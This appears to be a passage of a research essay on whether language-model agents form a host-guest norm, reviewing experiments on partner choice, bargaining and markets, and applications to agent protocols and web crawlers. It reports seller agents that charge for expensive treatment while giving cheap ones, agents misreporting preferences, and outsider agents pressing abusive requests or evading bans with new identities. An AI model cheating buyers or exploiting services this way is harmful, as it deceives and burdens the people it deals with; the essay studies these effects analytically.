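A visitor that remembers only two meetings will keep yielding, however many hosts have yielded to it. If it remembers five, it can learn to attack. Short memory helped Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents agree on a name, but here it would keep visitors following the norm they started with. To learn to attack, a visitor would also have to meet hosts that yield, which is unlikely if they all run the same model and share its norm of respecting owners.

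Retraining the agents on their own meetings could remove this limit by changing their starting point. Without retraining, an experiment that clears the agents' memories between games would mostly measure what they learned from human text. To separate that from what they learn by choosing partners, an experimenter could give the roles meaningless names, let the agents keep a long record of past games, and then repeat the test with "host" and "guest".

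## Whom do language-model agents choose, and do they use the leverage that choice gives?

Foley and colleagues' simulated populations reach the host-guest norm because hosts that yield attract more visits and their visitors then learn to attack. Language-model agents might instead choose partners for reasons unrelated to yielding, or find accommodating partners but never ask them for more. No experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence, but several studies have looked at whom these agents connect to, and simulated markets give some idea of how they use a choice of partners.

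### Popular, similar or accommodating?

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) had language models build networks of 200 members, one newcomer at a time. Each newcomer saw the existing connections and picked a member to connect to. Every model favored members who already had many connections. GPT-3.5's preference was fairly weak, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the best-connected member, which produced star-shaped networks.

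Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, found the same when the models had less information. They collected more than a million decisions from four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members, with the number of connections each had, and chose two to five of them. Suppose four members have 7, 6, 4 and 2 connections. Under ordinary preferential attachment, a newcomer making one connection would have a 7/19 (37%) chance of picking the first. The models' choices were closer to always picking the member with the most connections.

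A star also forms in the 2018 simulations, around an agent that yields to everybody, but there the visitors come because they have done well with that agent. The members of these networks had never interacted, so the models couldn't have been choosing hosts because they yield. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may have chosen by the number of links, the only information they were given.

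The models also used other information when they had it. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each member one attribute, such as age, gender or political orientation, newcomers often chose members similar to themselves over the most popular ones, especially when they shared the same politics. Papachristou and Yuan estimated how much each factor affected models' choices among 15 candidates from a Facebook network of 769 people at Caltech. For GPT-4, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 7, while the same increase in popularity multiplied them by about 1.5. In a separate test with invented profiles, even a shared favorite color attracted agents about as much as a shared hobby.

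In data from a company, the preference for similarity reversed. Employees' agents often connected to managers, which Papachristou and Yuan attribute to career prospects. Of these results, this comes closest to choosing partners for what they can provide. But it isn't a preference for partners who give way, and a manager may be less likely to give way than a colleague.

Papachristou and Yuan also ran a version in which the chosen member had to confirm the connection, and it always did. In at least this respect, these agents resembled the simulated hosts, which also turned nobody away.

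### What a popular hub would do to the norm

It matters why a hub is popular. If each host i receives a share wᵢ of the visits and yields with probability yᵢ, a visitor meets a yielding host with probability

Σ wᵢyᵢ = m + N × cov(w, y),

where m is the average yielding rate, N is the number of hosts, and cov(w, y) is the covariance between visits and yielding. When visits are proportional to yielding, the last term is the v/m from the earlier calculation. When visits depend on popularity, politics or a favorite color, and these are unrelated to yielding, the covariance is zero on average and choosing partners gives visitors no advantage.

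The visits could still be extremely concentrated. Take the earlier population with x = 0.3 and y = 0.6, in which half the hosts yield 20% of the time and half yield 60%. Visitors do better by attacking if their host yields more than about 43% of the time. If they all visit the same host, it is as likely to be one that yields 20% of the time as one that yields 60%. They will learn to yield to the first kind and attack the second. The first kind would be an aggressive hub, which never forms in the 2018 simulations.

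Popularity could help visitors if it reflected other agents' experience. If the first visitors returned to hosts that yielded, later visitors who copied them would find those hosts without trying any others, and the population might move towards the host-guest norm faster than the simulated learners do. But copying would also amplify mistakes, since a host that became popular by accident would look just as attractive. We can't tell from either network study which effect is stronger, because popularity in both studies did not reflect how agents had treated others.

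### Deciding whom to listen to

Agents that work together on a task do have something to judge each other by. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), agents built up connections over 100 steps while they answered questions or debated. One agent sent another a message arguing for a connection, and the recipient decided how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to give it.

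Communication concentrated on some types of agent. Stronger models usually became more influential, as GPT-4.1 did over GPT-4.1 mini, but instructions could outweigh ability. When all agents ran Gemini 3.5 Flash, those told to explain answers became more influential than those told to verify them, and agents that argued for a position in a debate became more influential than their opponents. This held even when the verifiers and opponents ran a stronger Gemini model than the explainers and proponents.

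Agents may simply favor messages that contain an answer over messages that question one. This explanation is simpler than treating explainers as yielding hosts and verifiers as aggressive ones. An explainer does offer something and a verifier does object, but a proponent in a debate isn't yielding to anybody.

The agents also had less freedom than the word "autonomous" suggests, because a program proposed the pairs and the agents then decided how strong each connection should be. The program selected a type more often if that type already had more communication, so the experiment's design partly caused prominent types to become more prominent. Within each type, the program picked agents at random, so the results are more about types of agent than about individual hubs.

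*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) comes closer to letting agents choose partners by how they behave. Its eight agents act towards their neighbors in a network, then decide whether to keep, drop or add a tie. But chance determines which tie an agent may reconsider, and the study is about how much agents cooperate, not which of them yields.

### Fifty agents with nothing to do

All of these experiments give the agent a candidate or a list of candidates. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) instead let 50 agents talk to whomever they liked. The agents had different personas and separate memories but no task. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, using Qwen3.5-122B.

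In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others in the first hours and then settled into a few lasting pairs rather than all gathering around a lasting hub. From one hour to the next, 57% of newer contacts fell silent and only about 4% became sustained, which Alisch and colleagues define as at least seven consecutive hours of contact. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than the individual agents' sociability would explain.

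Similarity in personality did little to predict which pairs lasted, and what the two agents expressed when they first met was a better predictor. Alisch and colleagues measured this expression from the model's internal activations. Pairs whose emotions were both strong and alike were 1.24 times as likely as average to become sustained, and the figure for expressed character traits was 1.30. These modest effects did not improve predictions that already accounted for how much a pair talked, and they did not appear in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

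Alisch and colleagues think their results differ from those of the earlier network studies because agents choose by attributes when they are given a list of people with their attributes, but by how the conversation goes when they meet people in conversation. If so, agents that could see how hosts had treated earlier visitors might well choose hosts by that treatment.

But the lasting pairs wouldn't necessarily favor visitors. In about 82% of private-message ties, both agents messaged each other, so it's unclear which one chose the other. And if agents prefer partners who express the same things they do, a demanding visitor and an accommodating host may be a poor match. Alisch and colleagues also expect agents with a shared task or scarce resources to keep more contacts than these agents did.

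### Buyers who crowd onto the cheapest seller

In a market, a buyer can see at least one kind of concession, a lower price, before it chooses a seller. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) set up markets for services whose quality the buyer can't judge, such as car repairs. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1.

Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which, but the seller can tell. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. A treatment that costs the seller 6 solves both kinds, and one that costs 2 solves only small problems. In the least regulated version, the seller may provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers see all the prices and either choose a seller or stay out and get 1.6.

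The table covers the 16-round markets in which buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. The figures for people come from an older laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Who sells | Buyers per active seller | Average price paid | Big problems given the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1.5 | 5.80 | 64% |
| **Agents with no stated aim** | 3.1 | 4.63 | 87% |
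| **Agents told to maximise their own payoff** | 2.7 | 4.11 | 100% |
| **Agents told to care only about fairness** | 2.9 | 5.32 | 5% |

If four buyers picked sellers at random, an active seller would have about 1.5 buyers on average, so the human buyers were hardly more concentrated than they would be by chance. The language-model buyers concentrated on one or two sellers. Erlei and Meub compare this to textbook price competition, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers.

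This is the best evidence that language-model agents concentrate their visits on partners that make concessions. The hub attracts buyers because of what it concedes, not because it is popular, since buyers see only their own history. But buyers respond only to concessions they can see. Most of these sellers lowered their prices and then recovered the money by not solving the problem, so a host that only looked accommodating would attract these visitors just as well.

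### Do the buyers become demanding?

Evidence from the same market is mixed on whether agents use their leverage. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, almost no buyer accepted the opening prices. Sellers then cut them, and from the fourth round nearly all buyers took part. The buyers used leverage by staying out until prices fell, whether or not they intended to.

They didn't hold out for honest treatment. If sellers always provide the cheap treatment, it works half the time, so a buyer who pays p expects 0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p. That is better than staying out only if p is below 3.4. At the average price of 4.11, a buyer expects about 0.9 and would do better to take the 1.6. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers together earned 55, when staying out would have earned them 102. (When buyers couldn't recognise sellers, they earned 160, although prices and cheating were about the same.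 It isn't clear why, so the prices are a better guide than these totals.)

Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers look at the price and not at the seller's incentives. That seems right, but the buyers' behavior looks less foolish for two reasons. First, human buyers in the older experiment also earned less than they would have by staying out, an average of 0.94 per round. Second, all four sellers in a market had the same instructions. When every seller cheats, a buyer gains nothing by switching, just as a visitor gains nothing by changing hosts under an established ownership norm. A market that mixed honest and dishonest sellers would be a fairer test of whether buyers move to the honest ones.

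### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had more to gain from comparing partners. In their simulated market, some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. Only the customers' agents can search for partners, so they control the tie, as visitors do in the 2018 simulations. The customers' agents can contact as many businesses as they like, ask questions, wait for offers and pay for the one they prefer. Their instructions are to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

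The agents usually accepted the first offer, between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In that case, the mildest, the model accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

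The agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When a search returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Taking the first offer does no harm when all offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list brings in more unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrive early and get accepted.

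For the host-guest norm, this means visits go to fast hosts. Unless fast hosts also yield more, the covariance between visits and yielding is again zero. A business gains little by cutting its price and a great deal by replying sooner, so competition between hosts no longer pushes them to yield.

Bansal and colleagues point out that no agent in this market learned from one purchase to the next. The experiment therefore shows how these agents behave before they learn from experience. It can't show whether a buyer that remembered its last twenty purchases would begin to wait for better offers.

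### Why being free to leave is not enough

The simulated visitors don't compare offers or make threats either, but they try many hosts and often attack, so they learn from experience how their options compare.

An agent that accepts the first reasonable offer lacks both kinds of experience. It meets few hosts, and it never finds out what asking for more would have earned. Suppose x = 0.2, y = 0.6, and a visitor keeps going to a host that yields 60% of the time. Attacking earns the visitor 0.60 on average, and yielding earns it 0.44. A visitor that attacks half the time will soon learn that attacking earns more. If it attacks in only 2% of its visits, its habit of attacking grows very slowly, because it can only reinforce attacks it makes. With the 2018 learning rule and δ = 0.01, it would need roughly 1,100 visits to that host before it attacked half the time.

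A language model needn't learn that slowly, since it can draw a conclusion from a record of just a few past meetings. But the record has to include some attempts to get better terms. A buyer that has always accepted the first offer has no evidence that sellers would have gone lower.

Being able to leave could also work as a threat, but only if visitors do leave hosts that treat them badly. In the credence market, where buyers can't judge the services they buy, buyers left sellers over high prices but not over cheating, and sellers lowered their prices and kept cheating.

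### Do newer agents press harder?

Several experiments with newer models still find choices that depend on order and presentation. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had two small GPT-5.4 models choose between pairs of software tools. When the two descriptions were identical, the models chose the first tool about 86% of the time, a lead of about 72 percentage points. Adding praise to a description raised a tool's share by about 43 points. Claude favored the second tool, though that test was more exploratory. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly prefer whatever comes first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats this order bias as something a model must overcome before its choices reveal any preference.

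These are choices from a list, and models may behave differently when they bargain. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested leverage most directly, by having models negotiate for a house. Some buyers were told that they had no other leads and a family in urgent need of more space, while others were in a strong position. A buyer with good alternatives ought to concede less, but only GPT-4.1 nano did, with a peak concession rate of 0.26 when it was strong and 0.73 when it was weak. The other models bargained in much the same way whatever their alternatives.

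Which agent makes the first offer can matter more than which one could walk away. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers generally paid more when the seller opened with a higher price, and less when they made the first offer. A visitor that states its terms on arrival might therefore do well even if it doesn't consider going elsewhere.

Some recent models are far more patient than the shoppers in Bansal and colleagues' market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had models trade in a market where buyers and sellers post prices. A trader can accept the best price on the other side or wait for the gap between the two sides to close. The larger Gemini model accepted when the gap was still about $0.50 on average, while the larger GPT model nearly always waited until it was close to zero. Waiting risks ending the round without a trade, so the GPT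 model gave up some certainty for a better price. This is a clear exception to the habit of taking the first offer, although the traders were responding to posted prices, not choosing partners.

Agents can also choose partners strategically when the rules make the benefit of doing so clear. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted. The Boston mechanism fills places by first choices before it considers second choices, so an agent can get a better match by listing a safer option first. The agents misreported their preferences extensively when doing so benefited them.

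The strongest counterexample is the seller agent in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which was trained with reinforcement learning to bargain with several buyers and decide whom to address next. In one sale, it had an item listed at $34.99 and three buyers whose budgets it couldn't see. Two stuck to their opening offers. The third had raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00, so the seller returned to that buyer, insisted on the full list price, and sold the item for $32.50. That buyer had the highest budget of the three.

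Like the simulated visitors, this seller tried several partners, concentrated on the one that gave way, and then asked that one for more. A single sale doesn't show how often this happens, and the agent had training that ordinary shopping agents may lack. But the sale suggests that the other agents were passive because of how developers trained and instructed them, which could change quickly. Here the seller chose whom to approach, so an advantage for the side that chooses won't necessarily help buyers.

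## What would a host-guest norm mean for AI agents in use?

Nobody seems to have reported a host-guest norm among AI agents in use, so we can only infer its likely effects from the payoffs, the simulations, and how existing systems divide the roles.

### Who would be the host?

The table applies the two roles to four kinds of system. The visitor is whichever side starts the meeting.

| System | Visitor | Host, and how it can refuse | What they may dispute | Who learns |
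|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-to-agent protocol** | Client agent | Service agent, by rejecting the task | Deadlines, extra work, whose terms apply | Either agent, if its operator keeps records |
| **Automated market** | Usually the buying agent | Selling agent, by making no offer | Price and terms | Either agent, or its developers |
| **Web crawling** | Crawler | Website, by blocking or charging | Use of the content, and who pays for it | Mostly the people who run each side |
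| **Shared software project** | Contributing agent | Maintainer, by closing the proposal | Whose version the project adopts | The maintainer, and the agent if it has a memory |

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent hand work to another, which a different company may run. Google released it in April 2025, and more than 150 organizations support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. A service agent publishes a card that lists its skills, address and how to log in. A client agent reads the card and sends a message, and the service agent usually opens a task in reply. The client can't see the service agent's model, memory or tools.

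Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents version 1.0 of A2A, in which the service agent can reject a task when it arrives or at any later point before it ends, and the client can cancel a task. An earlier specification from Google required service agents to authenticate every request. So A2A hosts have much more control than the simulated hosts of 2018, which had to accept every guest.

Every A2A message also has a role field that shows whether the client or the service agent sent it. Agents need this cue to follow a host-guest norm, but they did not have it in most of the reinforcement-learning experiments.

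The roles can change from one exchange to the next, since any agent can act as the client or the server, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. But a hotel's booking agent will mostly receive requests, and a traveler's assistant will mostly send them. A market can also fix the roles completely. In the one Bansal and colleagues simulated, the customers' agents are always the visitors.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Website owners can state their wishes about crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but the file doesn't block anything. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that for about 30 years, most sites tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return. Lee and Becker work at Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and can block crawlers on an owner's behalf.

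An agent contributing to a software project proposes a change. The maintainer can accept it, ask for revisions, close it or ignore it. The two might dispute whether the agent has to rewrite its code to suit the project's design.

### Where the payoffs don't fit

In the hawk-dove game, a host does better by yielding to a hawk than by fighting. But a maintainer who gets a bad proposal does better by refusing it, whatever the contributor does, because closing it takes a minute and accepting it means looking after faulty code for years. This is the high-stakes case from *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, in which the owner prevails without a convention.

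Crawling fits only partly, because a crawler's visit can help or harm the site. A search crawler brings readers, but a crawler that collects training data may bring none, and AI answers can replace readers' visits to the site. Suppose a site gains 0.5 from appearing in search results and loses 0.3 from giving away training data. If separate crawlers do these jobs, the site admits the search crawler, blocks the other, and gains 0.5. If one crawler does both, the site gains 0.2 by admitting it and nothing by blocking it. So the site admits it, although it would have blocked a crawler that only collected training data.

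Those numbers are invented, but such bundling is common. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that mixed-use crawlers made up over 36% of the crawler activity Cloudflare could classify by purpose in mid-2026. They single out Google, whose crawler combines search with AI uses and whose search engine accounts for about 88% of referrals to websites. A site that blocks this crawler loses far more than a simulated host does by turning away one visitor.

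Deployed agents also often act in turn instead of choosing simultaneously. If a visitor opens with a demand it can't take back, the host gets 0.2 by yielding and nothing by fighting, so it yields. This looks like a host-guest norm, but it requires no convention or experience. If the host instead publishes terms it can't change, the visitor faces the same choice and yields, so the host takes the prize. Before calling such a pattern a norm, an observer should check which side committed first.

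### When the roles are fixed

The remaining calculations assume that the payoffs fit, with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6. The table compares agents that make one visit and host one visitor per round with agents that only visit or only host.

| | Both roles, per round | Only visits, per meeting | Only hosts, per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host-guest norm** | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Ownership norm** | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

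Agents that host and visit equally often earn the same under either norm. When roles are fixed, the host-guest norm gives a lasting advantage to the people or companies that the visitors act for, and the ownership norm gives one to those that the hosts act for.

This matters even if the roles aren't completely fixed. An agent that is the visitor in a share s of its meetings averages 0.2 + 0.8s under the host-guest norm and 1 − 0.8s under the ownership norm. If it visits in 60% of its meetings, those averages are 0.68 and 0.52.

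However, each side's payoffs run from its own worst outcome at 0 to its own best at 1, so a payoff of 1 against 0.2 doesn't mean that the visitor gets five times as much money. One side may also have more at stake. Suppose that a disputed refund matters three times as much to a small shop as to its customer, who is the visitor. Measured in the customer's units, the host-guest norm then produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 per meeting, and the ownership norm produces 0.2 + 3 × 1 = 3.2. If the shop and the customer took turns visiting each other, both norms would produce the same total. When the roles are fixed, the choice of norm can affect the total as well as who gets it.

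A fixed host can still do well if it has many visitors. With five visitors per round, it earns 5 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a visitor earns from one visit, and with 100 it earns 20. The number of visitors it gets depends largely on the number of hosts. If 1,000 buyers each make one visit, ten sellers earn 20 each on average, but 500 sellers earn only 0.4 each. A large platform might therefore accept a norm that leaves small sellers with very little.

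Whether a host-guest norm is a problem depends on who the hosts are. If they are shops, it looks much like ordinary competition, and customers will probably welcome it. The norm is harder to defend when the hosts are volunteers who maintain free software, since they earn nothing from being popular.

### Outsiders that only take

When agents alternate between hosting and visiting, a host that yields gets its turn when it visits. An outsider that only visits collects 1 every time and never has to yield. Under the game's payoffs, this doesn't hurt the hosts, because each extra visit still earns them 0.2.

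It does hurt them if visits are a burden. Suppose a service loses 0.05 whenever it gives in to an abusive request and 0.1 whenever it argues about one. Giving in loses less, so a simple learner keeps doing it. Simulated agents make one visit per round, but a program can easily make a thousand. The service would lose 50 by giving in to a thousand abusive requests, and nothing by refusing to deal with the outsider at all.

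The outsider only has to discover that insisting works; it doesn't have to understand the norm either. Partner choice doesn't protect against this, because in Foley and colleagues' simulations it isolated strong aggressors only when they were hosts.

### When two norms meet

Two groups of agents might develop separately, settle on opposite norms and later start dealing with each other. The table shows what would happen.

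| Visitor's norm | Host's norm | Result | Visitor earns | Host earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host-guest** | Host-guest | Host yields | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Ownership** | Ownership | Visitor yields | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Host-guest** | Ownership | Fight | 0 | 0 |
| **Ownership** | Host-guest | Both yield and share | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If visits between the groups are equally common in both directions, half of them end in a fight, and the average payoff across all these visits is 0.3. Agents would do slightly better, averaging 1/3, if everybody ignored the roles and randomized. Tests within either group would not have revealed the problem, because each group's norm worked well there.

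Agents would also find a clash of norms hard to diagnose. If a client that uses version 0.3 of the A2A protocol contacts a service agent that supports only 1.0, it gets an error that names the problem, and the service's developer can fix it by supporting both versions. A clash of norms gives no such error and looks like an ordinary failed negotiation, so each side may conclude that the other is unreasonable.

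Partner choice should make the fights less common, but mainly because agents avoid each other. Visitors with the host-guest norm earn 1 from hosts that share the norm, and so yield, and nothing from hosts that don't. Visitors with the ownership norm earn 0.6 from hosts that yield and 0.2 from the others. Both groups should therefore move to the hosts that yield. The other hosts would lose their visitors, and a simple learner can't learn to yield without visitors. If visitors need something that only the unyielding hosts offer, such as the records of a particular hospital, they can't avoid those hosts, and the fights continue until one side adapts.

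### A norm that no developer chose

Developers can inspect an agent's instructions, but a norm of this kind depends on the whole population. The collective bias in Ashery and colleagues' naming games suggests that testing a single agent may not reveal it. A company might find that its sales agent gives discounts to every buyer that insists, even though the agent's instructions don't mention this. The agent may still have responded sensibly to each buyer.

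Checking for such a norm would be fairly easy in A2A, because the messages already show who started each task. An operator could record which side gave way and compare hosts with guests. For agents that have both roles, it could check whether the same agent yields as a host and insists as a guest. Defining what counts as giving way is difficult, because the protocol has no field for it and the definition would differ between a dispute about a deadline and one about a refund.

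### Letting hosts refuse or charge

The right to refuse mainly helps hosts that find visits a burden or have limited room, but charging can help even a host that wants the visit. Suppose each visitor pays the host 0.4 on arrival. Under the host-guest norm, each then ends up with 0.6. Because the visitor has already paid when the meeting begins, the fee doesn't change which action is best. In theory, the norm should therefore survive, with only the division of payoffs changing.

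Competition between hosts limits what they can charge. If another host yields for free, visitors will go there instead. A host with unlimited room would even gain by paying visitors up to 0.2 to come. Fees can last only if visitors can't easily replace the host or if many hosts charge at once.

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system of this kind for websites, initially offered as a private test. The site owner can give each crawler free access, charge it a fixed price per request, or block it. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a refusal that includes the price. A crawler can also state a maximum price in advance. It pays only the site's price if its maximum is higher, and gets nothing if its maximum is lower. So the host commits to a price first, and the visitor can only accept it or leave.

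Default settings can make many hosts act together. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, new domains on Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with ads but allow search crawlers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the defaults would also apply to users of the free service who hadn't changed their settings. A crawler that is blocked on a large share of the web can't simply switch to another site. This resembles an agreement among hosts, although each owner can opt out.

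Unbundling was harder because, under the July plan, a site that blocked training would also have blocked mixed-use crawlers such as Google's. In August, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported a distinction between transparent and opaque crawlers. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a way for sites to stay in search results while disallowing training, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. In the earlier example, this would let the site earn 0.5 instead of 0.2 if the crawlers' operators respect its choice.

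Weiss and colleagues argue that blocking has made content scarce and given publishers leverage, and they count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Cloudflare sells the blocking tools and the count starts well before the company began blocking training crawlers by default in July 2025.

### Limiting capacity

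Limiting how many visitors a host can serve should weaken the host-guest norm among agents that look ahead. A host that abandons the ownership norm to attract visitors eventually earns 0.2 per visit instead of 1, so it needs more than five times as many visits to earn more in the long run. A cap that keeps visits below that level removes the incentive, at least for hosts that count rewards beyond the first few rounds.

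Simple learners don't calculate like this, so a cap would probably affect them less. A cap also turns away visitors that the host would have liked to serve. It suits a maintainer with ten hours a week for reviews better than a website that can serve another page at almost no cost.

### Writing the right of way into a protocol

A protocol could tell agents who gives way, as traffic rules do for drivers, so that they don't have to learn it by trial and error. If the payoffs are those of a hawk-dove game, announcing the rule may be enough, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. A2A already has room for such a rule, since a service agent's card can list extensions to the protocol and mark one as required, which obliges clients to comply with it. A card could therefore declare who gives way in a dispute. This would also help with clashes between norms, since a client would know what the host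 expects before sending its first message.

When roles are fixed, any rule that always favors the host or always favors the visitor has the distributive problem described above. A coin toss avoids it because each side takes the prize in half of the meetings, so both average 0.6 without fighting or needing to switch roles.

For the coin toss to be fair, each agent would have to commit to a secret number before either revealed its own. They couldn't use an identifier that the protocol already generates, for example by letting the visitor win when it is even. In A2A, the client creates the message's identifier and the service agent creates the task's, so whichever agent supplied the number could pick a winning one. Combining the two identifiers wouldn't help, because the service agent sees the client's before creating its own.

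Such a rule can't prevent a fight when one side does better by fighting. For example, a maintainer won't let a coin toss decide whether to accept a proposal that would harm the project.

### A coordinator that recommends actions

A coordinator can replace a coin flip and take more into account. If its recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation it receives, as long as the others follow theirs.

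*Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) simulated such a coordinator at a busy airport with two runways and five airlines. The coordinator recommended which aircraft should leave their gates, and the airlines decided for themselves. As traffic grew, the recommendations led to lower delay costs than first come, first served, the usual practice. The full calculation took too long once there were nine aircraft per four-minute decision period. An approximation was still fast enough with 14, the most tested, but lost some of the improvement. First come, first served is a fixed right-of-way rule, so this is some evidence that a well-informed coordinator can do better than such a rule.

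The coordinator has to know roughly what the agents want. In *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026) study what happens when a coordinator misjudges the agents' costs. Their coordinator makes a recommendation only if it has a chosen level of confidence that each agent will want to follow it. This cut the cost of coordination by up to 35% at intermediate confidence levels, but raising the level didn't always help.

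In the hawk-dove game, for example, suppose the coordinator estimates that a host gains 0.2 by yielding to a hawk instead of fighting, and that the error in this estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then there is a 16% chance that the host would do better by fighting. A coordinator that wants to be 80% sure the host will obey can still recommend yielding, but one that wants to be 90% sure can't, and it has no other way to prevent fights.

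A coordinator can also sometimes tell both agents to yield. It can do so in at most one meeting in five when x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, according to a formula that Puelma Touzel derives. If it did so more often, an agent told to yield would attack, because the other agent would be too likely to yield as well.

Partner choice could undermine any coordinator or coin flip that treats both sides equally. A visitor averages 0.6 with hosts that take part in such a scheme, but would earn 1 with a host that always yields. That host would earn 0.2 per visit instead of 0.6, so it gains by opting out only if doing so more than triples its visits. That seems quite possible on the web or in a large market. The scheme would then need to cover most hosts, or hosts would need to have limited room for visitors.

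### Lasting identities

Whether identity helps hosts or visitors depends on whose identity is visible. Visitors must recognize a host that yields in order to return to it. If hosts could change their names every round, choosing a partner would be no better than picking at random, and the visitors' advantage should disappear. A2A lets service agents sign their cards, which makes hosts easier to recognize and should strengthen the visitors' advantage.

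Identifying visitors helps hosts. Crawlers that take part in pay per crawl have to sign their requests so that nobody can impersonate them. Cloudflare also gives some crawlers and agents a "Verified" status, which they lose if they misuse what they collect. Lee and Becker call losing that status a real deterrent.

The deterrent works only if a new identity is hard to get. A visitor that attacks a host willing to share earns 1 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4 per attack. If hosts ban it after ten attacks, it has gained 4, and it will carry on under a new identity if one costs less than that. Making identities expensive solves this but shuts out small operators. Lee and Becker admit that their system of trust may not extend beyond users who can afford to be identifiable.

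If hosts can recognize strong visitors, a rule based on strength may also replace the host-guest norm, like the pecking orders among Rachum and colleagues' learners. An agent acting for a large company might then get its way both as a visitor and as a host, which would be worse for small operators than a norm that favors either hosts or guests.

### Let norms emerge or set them in advance?

The main argument for not imposing a norm is that designers often don't know the payoffs. A rule that hosts must yield would make sense where x = 0.2 but would encourage disobedience where x is negative, and the same protocol may have to handle both kinds of dispute. Agents that learn from their own meetings can adjust to each kind, and either norm is usually better than none.

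Those who set the rules also have their own interests. Cloudflare sells protection to websites, and Weiss and colleagues report that nearly 80% of leading AI companies also use its services. A company that runs a marketplace might favor whichever side pays it more. A norm that emerges from learning at least has no author who could bias it on purpose.

A norm can emerge without being fair or efficient. Partner choice can lead simple learners to the less efficient of the two host-guest norms. The outcome depends on who gets to choose, which in many systems a company decided when it designed the search function. Learning also takes time, and real customers would bear the losses from the agents' early fights.

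The case for a rule seems strongest where roles are fixed and one side can't leave, because the losing side then can't recover its losses. Designers don't necessarily have to decide who yields. They could let the agents settle that and correct the division with a fee, or use a fair coin. Where agents regularly switch roles and the stakes are small, there is much less to correct, and monitoring would probably be enough.

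Systems that change may be the hardest to judge. Agents on a new network might act as client and server about equally often and settle on a host-guest norm that disadvantages nobody. If a few large services later receive most of the requests, or most agents only send them, the same norm starts to move value from one group to another. The agents won't drop the norm on their own, because each host still does better by yielding to a visitor that insists.
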